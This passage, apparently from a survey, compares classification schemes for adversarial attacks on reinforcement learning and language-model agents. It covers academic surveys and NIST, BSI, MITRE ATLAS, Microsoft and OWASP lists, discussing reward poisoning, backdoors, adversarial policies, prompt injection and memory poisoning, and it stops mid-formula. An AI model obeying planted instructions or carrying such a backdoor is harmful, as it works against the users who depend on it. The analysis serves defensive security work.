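Xiao and colleagues, who also ran the experiments with altered physics, wanted to find kinds of attack that nobody had tried. They based their classification on the MDP, dividing attacks first by whether they change the agent's observations, its actions or the dynamics of its environment. They then divided them by whether the attacker knows the network's architecture, knows its parameters or can query it. They also noted whether the attacker can compute the change in real time, could make it physically, and uses earlier frames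 to attack later ones. Of the 12 attacks in their table, ten change observations, and only the one on dynamics is classed as physical. The classification doesn't cover attacks on rewards or attacks during training.

Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cover training as well. They sort attacks into four groups by target: the state space, the action space, the reward function and the model, meaning the trained network itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 survey, uses the same four. In both surveys, the model group combines attacks that alter the network's parameters with attacks that only copy its policy by watching it act, which leave the behavior of the owner's agent unchanged.

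Ilahi and colleagues describe the MDP as states, actions, rewards and transitions, and argue that this gives an attacker more targets than other kinds of machine learning do. But their four groups of attacks are the state space, actions, rewards and the model, with no group for transitions. Most attacks on transitions therefore fall under the state space, which has subgroups for observations, the environment, training data and sensors. Of the 28 papers in their table, 21 cover attacks on the state space, while actions, rewards and the model have three each (two papers count twice). Because three quarters of the papers are in one group, the four groups do little to distinguish them.

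### Sorting by how an attack changes the future

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) reduces the components an attack can alter to two: the observation function, which determines what the agent sees in each state, and the transition function. Because the survey is about training robust agents, its "attacker" also represents faulty sensors and inaccurate simulators.

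Researchers have good reason to separate false observations from altered transitions. A false observation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas an altered transition affects the future whatever the agent decides. The thought experiment about painted road markings relied on much the same difference.

When an autonomous car is about to change lanes, an attacker could turn the wheels further than the car's controller commanded, move the surrounding cars just before the manoeuvre, change their speed during it, or move them afterwards but before the car's next decision. Schott and colleagues count all four as altered dynamics. This makes action attacks, which the component schemes keep separate, one way of altering transitions, as the formula for $P_\nu$ also implied. Moving the surrounding cars just before the manoeuvre is a borderline case, because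 the car's decision is based on traffic that has changed by the time it acts. This is much like deceiving the car, although the attacker has not touched a sensor.

Their next division concerns the attacker's objective. A short-term attacker looks for the perturbed observation $x'$ that moves the agent's choice of action as far as possible from what it would have been:

$$\max_{x'} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x), \pi(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

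where $D$ measures the distance between two sets of action probabilities. A long-term attacker $\xi$ minimises the expected return over the whole episode, or maximises a reward of its own:

$$\min_{\xi} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{or} \quad \max_{\xi} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^{\xi}_t\Big]$$

This reflects the 100-step example, in which an attacker could flip 99 choices and do no harm. In practice the two objectives can be hard to separate. Schott and colleagues list Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack under short-term divergence because each perturbation pushes the agent towards one particular action, but the attacker's goal is to bring the agent to a state many steps away.

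Finally, they ask whether the attacker solves a new optimisation problem for every observation or trains a policy in advance to produce the perturbations. They call such a trained policy an "adversarial policy", which is a much wider use of the term than Gleave and colleagues' because it includes a network that edits the victim's camera image.

Schott and colleagues deliberately leave rewards out of this scheme. They argue that an agent uses its reward function only during training, so altered rewards are not a problem of robustness in use. This is true of a policy that its owner has frozen, but not of a news site that keeps learning from clicks, because it is still training while in use.

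### Sorting to choose a defence

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, had a practical complaint about earlier classifications, which is that they don't tell the designer of a particular system which defence to use. Their own scheme, in its revised version, starts from when the attack happens and what kind of security it violates:

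| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test time | Steer the agent to a chosen state; minimise its return | | Copy the policy |
| Training time | Plant a backdoor; teach bad behaviour in chosen states only | Teach a policy the attacker chose; prevent the agent from learning the right one | |

They then record what the attacker changes (the environment, state, observations, actions or rewards), what the attacker knows, and whether the attack needs its own agent. Unusually, they also record whether the victim learns alone or among other agents, whether it learns from fresh experience or stored data, and whether it builds a model of its environment.

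The table of defences has mostly the same columns, so a designer can look for a defence that matches a particular system and threat. For example, if a company trains a single agent on fresh experience and fears that somebody will corrupt its rewards to teach it a particular policy, one of the listed defences, a form of adversarial training, fits exactly. The table lists no defence against theft of a policy. A match means only that somebody has tested the defence in that setting. Demontis and colleagues found only two defences that researchers had tried on driving tasks, and none that anyone had tried on a real vehicle.

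The integrity and availability columns come from classifier security, and they fit agents less well. An evasion attack on a classifier spoils one answer and leaves the service running for everyone else, so it makes sense to call it an integrity violation. The attacker who keeps the car braking at the stop line forever by falsifying its position makes the car useless to its owner. That seems like a loss of availability, but the table lists it as an integrity violation because it happens at test time. The table lists one of the survey's examples, teaching a car to drive on the wrong side of the road, as an availability violation, even though the car does exactly what the attacker wanted.

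### The schemes compared

The table below shows each scheme's first criterion and where the scheme places two attacks that are hard to classify. "Fits" marks a placement that follows from a scheme's definitions when the scheme doesn't list the attack.

| Classification | Main dividing line | Further lines | Adversarial policy (Gleave and colleagues' sense) | Reward poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
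| Xiao and colleagues | Observations, actions or dynamics | Knowledge, speed, physical feasibility, use of earlier frames | Fits dynamics | No category |
| Ilahi and colleagues | State, action, reward or model | Point of access, training or test time, knowledge | State space, through the environment | Reward function |
| *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | State, action, reward or model | Observations or environment, training or test time, knowledge | Fits state space, through the environment | Reward function |
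| Schott and colleagues | Altered observations or altered dynamics | Short- or long-term objective, direct or learned attack, knowledge | Fits dynamics | Left out |
| Demontis and colleagues | Time of attack and type of violation | What the attacker changes, knowledge, type of victim | Test time, integrity, through the environment | Training time, availability or integrity |

All five can classify an adversarial policy as working through the environment, because that is where the opponent is. This classification explains little about how the harm arises. Gleave and colleagues' first adversarial blocker worked through what the runner saw, which is how an observation attack behaves by Schott and colleagues' reasoning about the future. The attackers that beat the retrained runners used physical contact, which is closer to altered dynamics. A scheme based on how the harm arises would therefore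 have to put two opponents from the same game into different classes.

Reward poisoning is harder to classify, because attackers often change something else at the same time. Rakhsha and colleagues studied both altered rewards and altered transitions. Ilahi and colleagues put that work under the reward function, while *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* discusses it under the environment, as part of the state space, and marks both state and reward in its table. *TrojDRL* added a patch to the screen and rewrote the reward. Ilahi and colleagues classify it as an attack on training data within the state space, Li and colleagues classify it as a reward attack, and Demontis and colleagues record both changes. Their scheme handles such attacks better because it lists the changed components, while the others allow only one category.

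### Where observations end and the environment begins

Li and colleagues list observations and the environment as separate targets, alongside rewards, actions and the policy. However, they find attacks on observations hard to tell apart from attacks on the environment, because the state and the environment can be part of what the agent observes. If an attacker puts an obstacle in front of a robot, both the world and the camera image change, and the image doesn't show which change caused the harm.

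The overlap matters most for attacks in the physical world. Demontis and colleagues list an attack that paints patterns on the street as a change to the environment, which accurately describes what the attacker changed, but by the map test it is usually closer to evasion. A designer choosing a defence needs to know both classifications, because better perception may protect a car from the paint but securing the camera's data connection will not.

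Researchers also disagree about how to classify attacks that involve rewards. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz published an attack in 2018 that alters what a Pong agent sees so that it pursues a reward chosen by the attacker. Li and colleagues call this a reward-based attack. Ilahi and colleagues and Demontis and colleagues call it an attack on observations, which seems right, because the attacker changes only what the agent sees in order to achieve the chosen reward.

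### Derived from classifier attacks, but not copied

Demontis and colleagues take a clear position on where these attacks come from. They regard attacks on reinforcement learning as adaptations of earlier attacks on classifiers, and they give the dates:

| Kind of attack | Earlier work on classifiers | First attack on reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs at test time | 2004–2005 | 2017 |
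| Poisoning that prevents correct learning | 2012 | 2017 |
| Targeted poisoning | 2017 | 2018 |
| Backdoor | 2017 | 2020 |
| Copying the model | 2016 | 2021 |
| Finding out whether certain data were used in training | 2015 | None found |

They found no reinforcement learning version of attacks that slow a system down either, although a delay could be especially dangerous for a car.

They also say that applying the older attacks to agents is "not straightforward". One difficulty is that the state may change while an attacker is still computing a perturbation for it, and there are usually far too many states to prepare a perturbation for each. Some attackers therefore compute a single perturbation in advance that works in many states. An attacker who plans a sequence of perturbations must also predict which states will come up.

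Copying an agent also differs from copying a classifier. A thief can copy a classifier by sending it separate inputs and training a substitute on the answers. Separate inputs reveal less about an agent, because its choices make sense as part of a sequence, and a deployed agent typically shows only its actions, without confidence scores. Ilahi and colleagues and Demontis and colleagues both describe an attack in which the thief trains a network to recognise from the victim's actions which learning algorithm trained it, then trains an imitator to behave the same way.

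The dates are good evidence that researchers borrowed the ideas, but weaker evidence that the attacks are the same, partly because the timeline groups attacks by when they happen and what their goal is. An attack with an old goal and a new method therefore doesn't show up as new. For example, Gleave and colleagues' blocker minimises the victim's return at test time, so it falls in the same row as a doctored spam email, even though the blocker edits nothing.

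Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning agents should in theory be more vulnerable than supervised models because their tasks have more parts. They describe a supervised learning task by two parts (data and labels) and a reinforcement learning task by at least four (states, actions, a policy and rewards). But this comparison is uneven, because it counts the agent's trained model, the policy, and leaves out the classifier's. Having more parts does give an attacker more places to start, as Ilahi and colleagues also argue, but it doesn't necessarily make any of them easier to attack.

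### What happens to "evasion" and "poisoning"

None of these schemes uses evasion and poisoning as its two main headings for attacks on agents. The change is clearest in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which sorts attacks on ordinary neural networks into evasion, poisoning, extraction and backdoors, but sorts attacks on agents by component. It still uses "poisoning" in the names of individual attacks. Ilahi and colleagues use "poisoning" only in descriptions. Xiao and colleagues and Schott and colleagues write of perturbing and altering instead.

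Demontis and colleagues stay closest to the older vocabulary. Their table has a column for poisoning, and two of their attacks have the word in their names, but they mostly write "test-time attack" where classifier researchers would write "evasion". Loose usage can also cause confusion. Li and colleagues write of choosing which frame "to poison" when they mean a frame shown to an agent that has finished training, which other researchers would call evasion.

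Classifying attacks by component is compatible with the older division into evasion and poisoning, since the component is where an attack happens and the older division is mostly about when. The two can be combined into a finer classification. Altering observations at deployment is ordinary evasion, and Lu and colleagues' cheap talk is an example of altering them in training. Altering rewards in training is reward poisoning, which roughly corresponds to giving a classifier false labels. Altering transitions is environment poisoning in training and a dynamics attack at deployment, and neither has a counterpart for an ordinary classifier.

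## How standards bodies and industry classify the attacks

Reinforcement learning researchers disagree about how to classify attacks on agents, but they all write about agents. Standards bodies and companies write for people who protect everything from spam filters to coding assistants. In their lists, an attack on an agent may have its own entry, share one with an attack on classifiers, or have no entry.

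### NIST's withdrawn draft of 2019

NIST published the first version of its taxonomy for comment in October 2019. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) draws on 13 earlier papers and describes each attack by its target, its technique and what the attacker knows. The targets include reinforcement learning, alongside supervised and unsupervised learning. The list of techniques doesn't distinguish between kinds of learning, so readers have to work out what poisoning or evasion means for an agent.

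Attacks that alter an agent's observations are easy to classify. Tabassi and colleagues write that the algorithms for crafting adversarial examples against classifiers are "equally applicable to reinforcement learning". Huang and colleagues had already shown this on Atari games. However, the tests on the simulated Ant robot showed that an algorithm can work against reinforcement learning without being the strongest attack available.

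Altered rewards are harder to classify. Tabassi and colleagues describe the training data of reinforcement learning as sequences of actions, observations and rewards, so tampering with a reward changes the training data and is therefore poisoning. But they divide the manipulation of existing data into changing labels and changing inputs, and a reward is neither a label nor an input. Fake restaurant ratings fit better, because the draft has a category called data injection for attackers who add new records without changing existing ones.

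The draft's targets include the "physical domain" of both a system's sensors and its output actions, so it would also cover an attacker who replaces a robot's motor commands. The six attacker capabilities in NIST's 2025 edition include nothing similar.

Tabassi and colleagues write that an integrity violation may make an agent act "unintelligently or with degraded performance". That describes a Pong player that misses the ball, but not the simulated vehicle that Ma and colleagues sent to a different destination by poisoning its rewards. The vehicle drove there competently, and an observer who didn't know its intended destination would have seen nothing wrong.

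The draft treats the consequences of an attack as a separate dimension, because they also depend on the defences and may differ from what the attacker intended. This suits agents rather well. Suppose one attacker flips 99 harmless choices out of 100, and another flips the single choice that matters. Both intend damage, but only the second does any. The later editions classify attacks by the attacker's goals instead, and these two attackers have the same goal.

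### The objection from the Software Engineering Institute

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the draft focused too heavily on classifiers. In SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, three of its researchers accept that most published work concerned classification, but they object that the draft, without warning the reader, carried this imbalance into definitions that were meant to be general.

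The draft's glossary defines a poisoning attack as one that aims to increase the number of misclassified samples at test time. Read literally, this excludes tricking a news site's learning algorithm into showing the worse of two articles, because the algorithm hasn't misclassified anything. SEI also points out that narrow definitions affect other definitions that depend on them. The glossary describes an attack detector as a mechanism that recognises adversarial examples, and it ties adversarial examples to wrong outputs on slightly altered inputs. A monitor like BehaviorGuard would not count as an attack detector, because it watches what an agent does and never inspects its inputs for tampering.

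SEI worried that organisations using other kinds of learning might underestimate their risk because the definitions would not prompt them to consider it. It asked NIST to state the gap openly. SEI claimed only that researchers understood attacks on reinforcement learning less well at the time, not that these attacks were different in kind.

A second, more fundamental criticism is that security specialists call a system secure or insecure only relative to a security policy, a statement of what the owner needs to protect. SEI gives the example of a camera program that counts people and sometimes misses anyone in a winter hat. If the program guards a door, the hat lets an intruder slip in behind an employee, which is a security violation. If it counts customers queuing in a shop, the same error only makes the count less useful. This judgement doesn't depend on whether somebody designed the hat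 to fool the camera.

The same reasoning applies to opponents trained to beat one victim. When someone uses a ring of stones to beat a Go program meant for practice, its owner loses nothing that needs protecting. The same moves would cost a website money if it paid a prize to anyone who beat the program. A taxonomy that sorts attacks by technique alone can't distinguish these cases.

SEI also found attacks that the draft had no name for. Owners of a deployed system often check it against benchmark data, and an attacker could tamper with those data to hide a drop in performance. For an agent, the check may be a run in a simulator. A dishonest developer of that simulator might plant a backdoor during training and also keep the later check from revealing it, though none of the experiments on malicious simulators tested this.

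### NIST's editions of 2023 and 2025

NIST withdrew the draft on March 8, 2023, and replaced it with another by different authors. The final version, labelled 2023, came out in January 2024. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along five dimensions. Only the second includes the kind of learning, which it combines with the stage at which the attack happens. The table of contents has no chapter on agents and no class of attacks on reinforcement learning.

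The executive summary of the 2025 edition drops the learning method from the second dimension and keeps only the stage, although the chapter on predictive AI still mentions both. This changes little in practice, because the chapter's main diagram sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, regardless of how the victim learned.

NIST still treats reinforcement learning as in scope, having announced the 2025 edition as covering attacks on "all viable learning methods", with reinforcement learning among the examples. In the text, Vassilev and colleagues include it in a list of learning paradigms and then write that data poisoning applies to all of them. They don't say this about model poisoning, where the attacker changes the parameters directly. They describe model poisoning as most common in federated learning (in which many users' devices train one model together) and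 in attacks through suppliers.

The edition's index has 23 numbered kinds of attack, counting only once those shared by predictive and generative systems. None refers to rewards, transitions or opponents. NIST therefore appears to accept that attacks on agents exist and to consider the general classes enough to cover them.

Some of these attacks fit the existing categories. Showing an Atari-playing agent a false frame is an evasion attack by any reasonable reading. Supplying a malicious simulator probably counts as control of source code, a capability that extends to third-party libraries. Backdoors also fit. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The opponent in *Fox in the Henhouse* likewise has to be present at both stages, although it only plays the game and edits no data.

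Adversarial policies fit the definition of evasion badly. Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion as modifying a test sample so that it stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. In "You Shall Not Pass", the blocker lying on the ground does not modify a sample, and the runner's view of it has no original to resemble. Even if the definition were stretched to count an ordinary blocker's behaviour as the original, the attack would not be similar to it at all.

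### Two chapters for one kind of system

Language model agents come under generative AI, in a different chapter. The 2025 edition added a section there called "Security of Agents", which takes up less than a page. Vassilev and colleagues treat these agents as exposed to the same prompt injection as other generative systems, but with greater risk because the agents can act through tools. The index lists indirect prompt injection under three goals: availability, integrity and privacy. It lists compromising connected resources under privacy.

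A Pong player and an email assistant are both agents, but they appear in different chapters. This division is hardest to apply to robots that run on vision-language-action models. These models developed from generative ones, but the usual attack on them, placing a patch in the camera's view, is a form of evasion, which the index lists only for predictive systems. NIST's announcement mentions evasion attacks on generative AI, so the omission may reflect labeling rather than a deliberate judgment.

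NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but as of November 2026 its publication page still showed the March 2025 edition. That edition predates most of the large hijacking tests and the attacks on OpenClaw.

NIST separates agents more clearly when it writes about protection. Its project on control overlays, which are sets of security measures adapted to a type of system, treats agents, language models, prediction and classification as four separate topics, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026). The choice of safeguards depends on what a system can do, so an agent with access to a bank account needs restrictions that a chatbot doesn't, even if the same planted text would fool both.

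### Germany's separate paper on reinforcement learning

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) began with a scheme much like NIST's. *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), its study of neural networks, covers three groups of attacks: evasion, poisoning and backdoors, and privacy attacks. It describes evasion broadly, as crafted inputs that shift a model's output. In April 2023, BSI published a short introduction for developers, *AI security concerns in a nutshell* (2023). Cyber Daily reported the same groups in BSI's guidance, except that it listed information extraction instead of privacy attacks.

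On January 11, 2024, within days of NIST's 2023 edition, BSI published a companion paper on reinforcement learning, which NIST has not done. *Reinforcement Learning Security in a Nutshell* outlines attacks on reinforcement learning systems and matching defences, for developers and expert assessors. BSI intends it as a basis for risk analysis.

The separate paper is some evidence that BSI thought assessors needed more than its general guide, but weaker evidence that BSI considers the attacks a distinct class. An agency might write separately about AI in hospitals because hospital staff need tailored advice, without believing that hospitals face a new kind of attack. The paper does prompt people assessing a system that learns from rewards to think about attacks on such systems, which is close to what SEI had asked of NIST in 2019.

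BSI has not given language model agents a class of their own either. According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, it uses the term "evasion attacks" for malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files. This follows from its definition of evasion, since a planted instruction is an input crafted to shift the output. NIST's index lists indirect prompt injection separately from evasion, so the two agencies put the fake email about a contract deadline into different classes even though they agree on what happened to the assistant.

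BSI's classification of hijacking as evasion may lead readers to look for the wrong remedy. The standard defence against evasion is to train a model so that small changes to its input don't alter its output. An email assistant can't use that defence in any simple form, because a short sentence in an email often should change what it does. The guidance itself, however, recommends technical filters, careful prompt design and organisational measures, according to The Decoder.

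The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also uses terms close to those for attacks on classifiers. Its *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) includes reinforcement learning among the learning paradigms it surveys, but the main threats it lists are evasion, poisoning, attacks that probe a model through queries, disclosure of models or data, compromised components, and malfunction. Like NIST's taxonomy, it treats agents as a kind of target and does not put attacks on them in a separate category.

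### MITRE ATLAS and the attacker's plan

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under their immediate goals, called tactics. Tactics include gathering information, gaining access, keeping that access and taking data out.

ATLAS therefore usually lists one attack under several entries. In the missed-deadline case, the attacker prepares a text, gets it into the inbox, has the model follow its instructions, and does damage by hiding a message from the user. Indirect prompt injection is the technique for only one of these steps. Because ATLAS was not meant to assign each attack to exactly one class, asking which class hijacking belongs to makes less sense here than it does for NIST. The catalogue is better suited to a defender who wants to know at which step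 an attack could be stopped.

ATLAS gained its first large set of attacks on agents in October 2025, when MITRE and the security company Zenity added 14 techniques and sub-techniques. These include planting text in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and sending data out through its own tools. MITRE recorded seven more techniques in early 2026 in its investigation of OpenClaw. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), published in May, reported the results of a project that started in 2024 and finished its latest phase with the April 2026 update. The project had contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. These cover language models as well as agents, so the total isn't a count of attacks on agents.

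Cunningham and Dotter describe agentic systems as able to make decisions, take actions and work across environments with less human oversight, a description that would include a driverless car. But the project's first scenarios for rehearsing attacks used prompt injection against company chatbots, and the additions of October 2025 also concern agents built on language models. The mix of contributors may partly explain this focus on language models. Of the 16 companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank, nine are banks or security firms, which are much more likely to run an AI office assistant than a walking robot.

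Two changes to MITRE's catalogue affect how far readers can trust it on new threats. MITRE now releases updates monthly, far more often than NIST does, and has added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Without such a filter, readers of a list that grows by dozens of entries in two years could not tell an attack that criminals use from one that a researcher demonstrated once.

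### Microsoft's two lists

In 2019 Microsoft published *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which divides failures into those an attacker causes on purpose and those that happen by accident. Of the 17 failures it lists, 11 are deliberate, including perturbed inputs, poisoning and backdoors. Reinforcement learning appears by name among the accidental failures, in the entries on reward hacking and on harmful side effects, where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal.

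The classification reflects what people worried about at the time. It puts the car's broken collision sensor under an entry that mentions rewards, but puts an attacker's deletion of the crash reports under general poisoning.

An adversarial policy falls between the accidental and deliberate halves of the classification. The accidental half includes natural adversarial examples, which are inputs that nobody has altered but that the model still gets wrong. A ring of stones on a Go board fits this description, except that an attacker has deliberately led the program into it. It does not fit the deliberate half either, because that half covers attacks in which the attacker has tampered with something.

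Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) covers agents built on generative models. It divides security and safety failures into novel ones, which occur only in agentic systems, and existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but may matter more in agents. The novel security failures include an attacker adding a malicious agent to a group, impersonating a trusted agent, or changing the order in which agents hand work to each other. The existing security failures include indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection, and poisoning an agent's memory.

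Microsoft sorts attacks by novelty more explicitly than the others do, and it does not class indirect prompt injection, the best-known attack on language model agents, as new. That is reasonable when agents are compared with other generative systems, as Microsoft does, because some of the systems in Greshake and colleagues' first demonstrations could do little more than answer questions. But an attack that is old by that standard can still have no counterpart among attacks on image classifiers.

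### OWASP's list for agentic applications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit organisation best known for its lists of the most common flaws in websites, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. "Agent goal hijack" comes first. The other nine are tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, supply chain flaws, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory and context, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of users' trust, and rogue agents.

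The entries overlap. Planted text might hijack an agent's goal, make it misuse a tool and cause cascading failures in other agents, which would fall under three entries. Like ATLAS, the list is more useful for checking a design than for deciding whether two attacks are of the same kind. "Cascading failures" and "rogue agents" are not attacks, since both can happen without an attacker.

OWASP uses "poisoning" more widely than Vassilev and colleagues, who confine it to training. Poisoned memory is text that a trained agent has stored and will read again. It arrives during deployment but changes the agent's later behaviour, much as poisoned training data would. Under the narrower definition, it counts as poisoning only if "training" includes anything that changes how the system will respond from then on, rather than just adjusting parameters. In that broader sense, an agent with a memory is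 always partly in training.

### Perceptual, cognitive and executive layers

A more ambitious scheme starts from the parts of an agent. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, divide attacks into three layers:

- Perceptual attacks distort what the agent observes, for instance by deceiving its sensors.
- Cognitive attacks corrupt its internal model of the world or its estimates of value.
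- Executive attacks take over the way it acts or get around the rules about which actions it may take, for example through a malicious wrapper around a tool.

The scheme covers both a robot and an email assistant, which NIST's does not. It also accounts for effects over time. Radanliev and colleagues argue that a limit on how much an attacker may change a single input can't fully describe the threat to an agent, because one misperception can affect later decisions. They want researchers to measure how far behaviour drifts over a whole run, as well as how often single outputs are wrong. Wu and colleagues' work supports this, since many of their robots failed after the patch had gone.

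But the layers overlap. Radanliev and colleagues give data poisoning as an example of a perceptual attack and discuss reward manipulation at the cognitive and executive layers. Yet altering a stored reward is a form of data poisoning, so the same act seems to belong to both the perceptual layer and a higher one. The overlap arises because the scheme mixes two questions, where the attacker interferes and which part of the agent goes wrong as a result. An attacker who changes a reward interferes with data and thereby corrupts an estimate of value. Altered observations can also lead to a wrong action, so nearly every successful attack eventually reaches the executive layer.

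Radanliev and colleagues write that risks at the two upper layers are hypotheses based on how agents are built, not attack classes established by experiments. In their experiments, they tested two well-known attacks on image classifiers but none on agents. The rest of their evidence comes from a review of 78 studies and from publication counts, with 101 records on attacks against agentic AI and 973 on attacks against AI generally.

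Those counts probably understate how much research exists. "Agentic AI" is a recent phrase, and people who have attacked Atari-playing agents and simulated robots since 2017 have mostly used the term "reinforcement learning". The review also leaves 48 records unaccounted for. It started with 660 and removed 312 duplicates, which leaves 348, but it reports screening only 300. Google Scholar and preprint servers, where much of the work on hijacking first appears, had also supplied 48 records.

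Some attacks are therefore better established than the word "hypotheses" suggests. Radanliev and colleagues list reward manipulation among the unproven risks, but researchers have proved theorems about how much tampering is enough, and experimental results are consistent with them. Language model agents had a public benchmark in 2024, and participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition hijacked them thousands of times. The word fits better for attacks on how an agent sets and revises its own goals over long periods, for which no comparable evidence exists.

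### Five attacks in eight schemes

The table places five attacks in each of these schemes. "S" marks a placement stated in the scheme, at least in general terms, and "I" marks one inferred from its definitions. The BSI row uses BSI's general scheme, not its paper on reinforcement learning.

| Scheme | Perturbed observation | Adversarial policy | Reward poisoning | Policy backdoor | Hijacked agent |
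|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabassi and colleagues, 2019 | Evasion (S) | No clear place (I) | Poisoning (I) | Poisoning (I) | No clear place (I) |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Evasion (I) | No clear place; evasion is nearest (I) | Data poisoning (I) | Backdoor poisoning (I) | Indirect prompt injection (S) |
| BSI, general scheme | Evasion (I) | Evasion, read broadly (I) | Poisoning and backdoors (I) | Poisoning and backdoors (I) | Evasion (S) |
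| MITRE ATLAS | Evading the model (I) | No close match (I) | Poisoning training data (I) | Poisoning data or manipulating the model (I) | Indirect prompt injection, with other techniques (S) |
| Microsoft, 2019 | Perturbation (I) | Between deliberate and accidental failures (I) | Poisoning (I) | Backdoor (I) | No clear place (I) |
| Microsoft, 2025 | No clear place (I) | No clear place (I) | No clear place (I) | No clear place (I) | Cross-domain prompt injection, an existing failure (S) |
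| OWASP, 2025 | No clear place (I) | No clear place (I) | No clear place (I) | Supply chain, if a supplier planted it (I) | Agent goal hijack (S) |
| Radanliev and colleagues, 2026 | Perceptual (S) | Perceptual, if it works by misleading the victim (I) | Cognitive or executive (S) | Cognitive (I) | Cognitive or executive (I) |

Two of these judgements could reasonably go the other way. Tabassi and colleagues don't list observation attacks on agents as such. The "S" is based on their remark that methods for making adversarial examples apply to reinforcement learning. Vassilev and colleagues write that data poisoning applies to every learning paradigm, which nearly states where reward poisoning belongs, but they don't say that a reward is data. Someone who accepts the 2019 draft's description of training data would change the "I" for reward poisoning to an "S".

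Most of the stated placements are in the last column. Five of the six schemes from 2022 or later have an explicit place for planted instructions, and they use four different names for the attack. Companies run the agents that these instructions target, attackers have gone after them, and the lists' maintainers hear about the attacks. Reward poisoning has had a precise theory since 2018, but only one of the eight schemes mentions it, as a hypothesis. The lists seem to follow incidents and commercial use more closely than research, which is a sensible way to set priorities. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence that an attack is unimportant or resembles one already on the list.

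The eight schemes cover adversarial policies least well. None specifies where they belong, and they count as evasion under BSI's or NIST's definition only on a generous reading. The reason is nearly always that the definitions require an attacker to alter something, such as an input, a record or a model, and an opponent can carry out this attack using only legal moves.

This affects testing. A company that used NIST's index to check a driving policy would put stickers on signs, look for backdoors and examine its training data. The index would not lead it to train a second car that obeys the traffic rules but makes the first one crash. KataGo was already superhuman at Go when researchers first ran the equivalent test on it, and it lost to the opponent they had trained.

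## The argument for a separate class, premise by premise

The case for treating attacks on agents as a class of their own rests on four premises:

1. The attacker aims at the agent's behaviour over time, not at one wrong output.
2. Some channels of attack, such as rewards and the way the world responds, have no counterpart in a classifier.
3. The attacker can adapt while the attack is under way.
4. Defences built for classifiers do not work on agents without changes.

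Researchers usually argue for one or two of these premises at a time. Schott and colleagues, for example, write that the components of reinforcement learning give attackers extra openings, while researchers working on provable defences stress that attackers adapt.

### Behaviour over time

Even an attacker who targets a classifier rarely wants a wrong output for its own sake. Someone who makes a car misread a sign wants a crash, and someone who gets a message past a spam filter wants somebody to open it. If this objection is right, "behaviour over time" only describes what every attacker hopes the error will lead to.

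The reply is that errors combine differently. Suppose a classifier labels $n$ inputs, and a wrong label on input $i$ costs its owner $c_i$. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta_i) \neq y_i]$$

If each change has its own size limit, the attacker's problem splits into $n$ separate problems, which the attacker can solve in any order. The problem doesn't split this way for an agent, because its second input depends on its first action. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, likewise finds attacks on trained models more interesting when the attacker acts several times and the order of the actions matters.

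The car at the stop sign shows the difference. Suppose the attacker can swap "approaching" and "waiting at the line" in either of the car's first two observations, or in both:

- Falsifying only the first sends the car straight through, and its value falls from 8 to −1, a loss of 9.
- Falsifying only the second makes the car brake once more at the line before it drives on. Its value is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, a loss of 1.8.
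- Falsifying both costs 9, not 10.8, because the car has already driven through by the time of the second observation.

If an attacker made a classifier mislabel two photographs, the losses would add up. Against an agent, the harm from one error depends on which other errors the attacker causes, so the premise holds in this narrower form. This is also why the rate of wrong actions was misleading in the 100-step example.

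### Channels that a classifier lacks

One could object that the supposedly new channels for attack are inputs and training data under other names. An altered road reaches the car as a different camera image, an opponent is part of what the agent sees, and a reward is one more entry in a training record. NIST's taxonomy comes close to this view when it applies the category of data poisoning to every kind of learning.

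We can test the objection by assuming the victim has perfect information. A classifier with perfect information that has learned the right rule makes no mistakes. The car on the icy road also had perfect information about its state and followed the best available policy, but its value was 3.5 instead of 8. Better perception can't restore the lost 4.5, so an attack on the dynamics isn't a kind of input attack.

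For rewards the objection is stronger. When an agent learns from a stored log, the attacker edits a file, much as someone changing labels would. One difference remains even then. Developers often alter rewards on purpose to speed up learning, which they call reward shaping, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues point to a well-known form of it that leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

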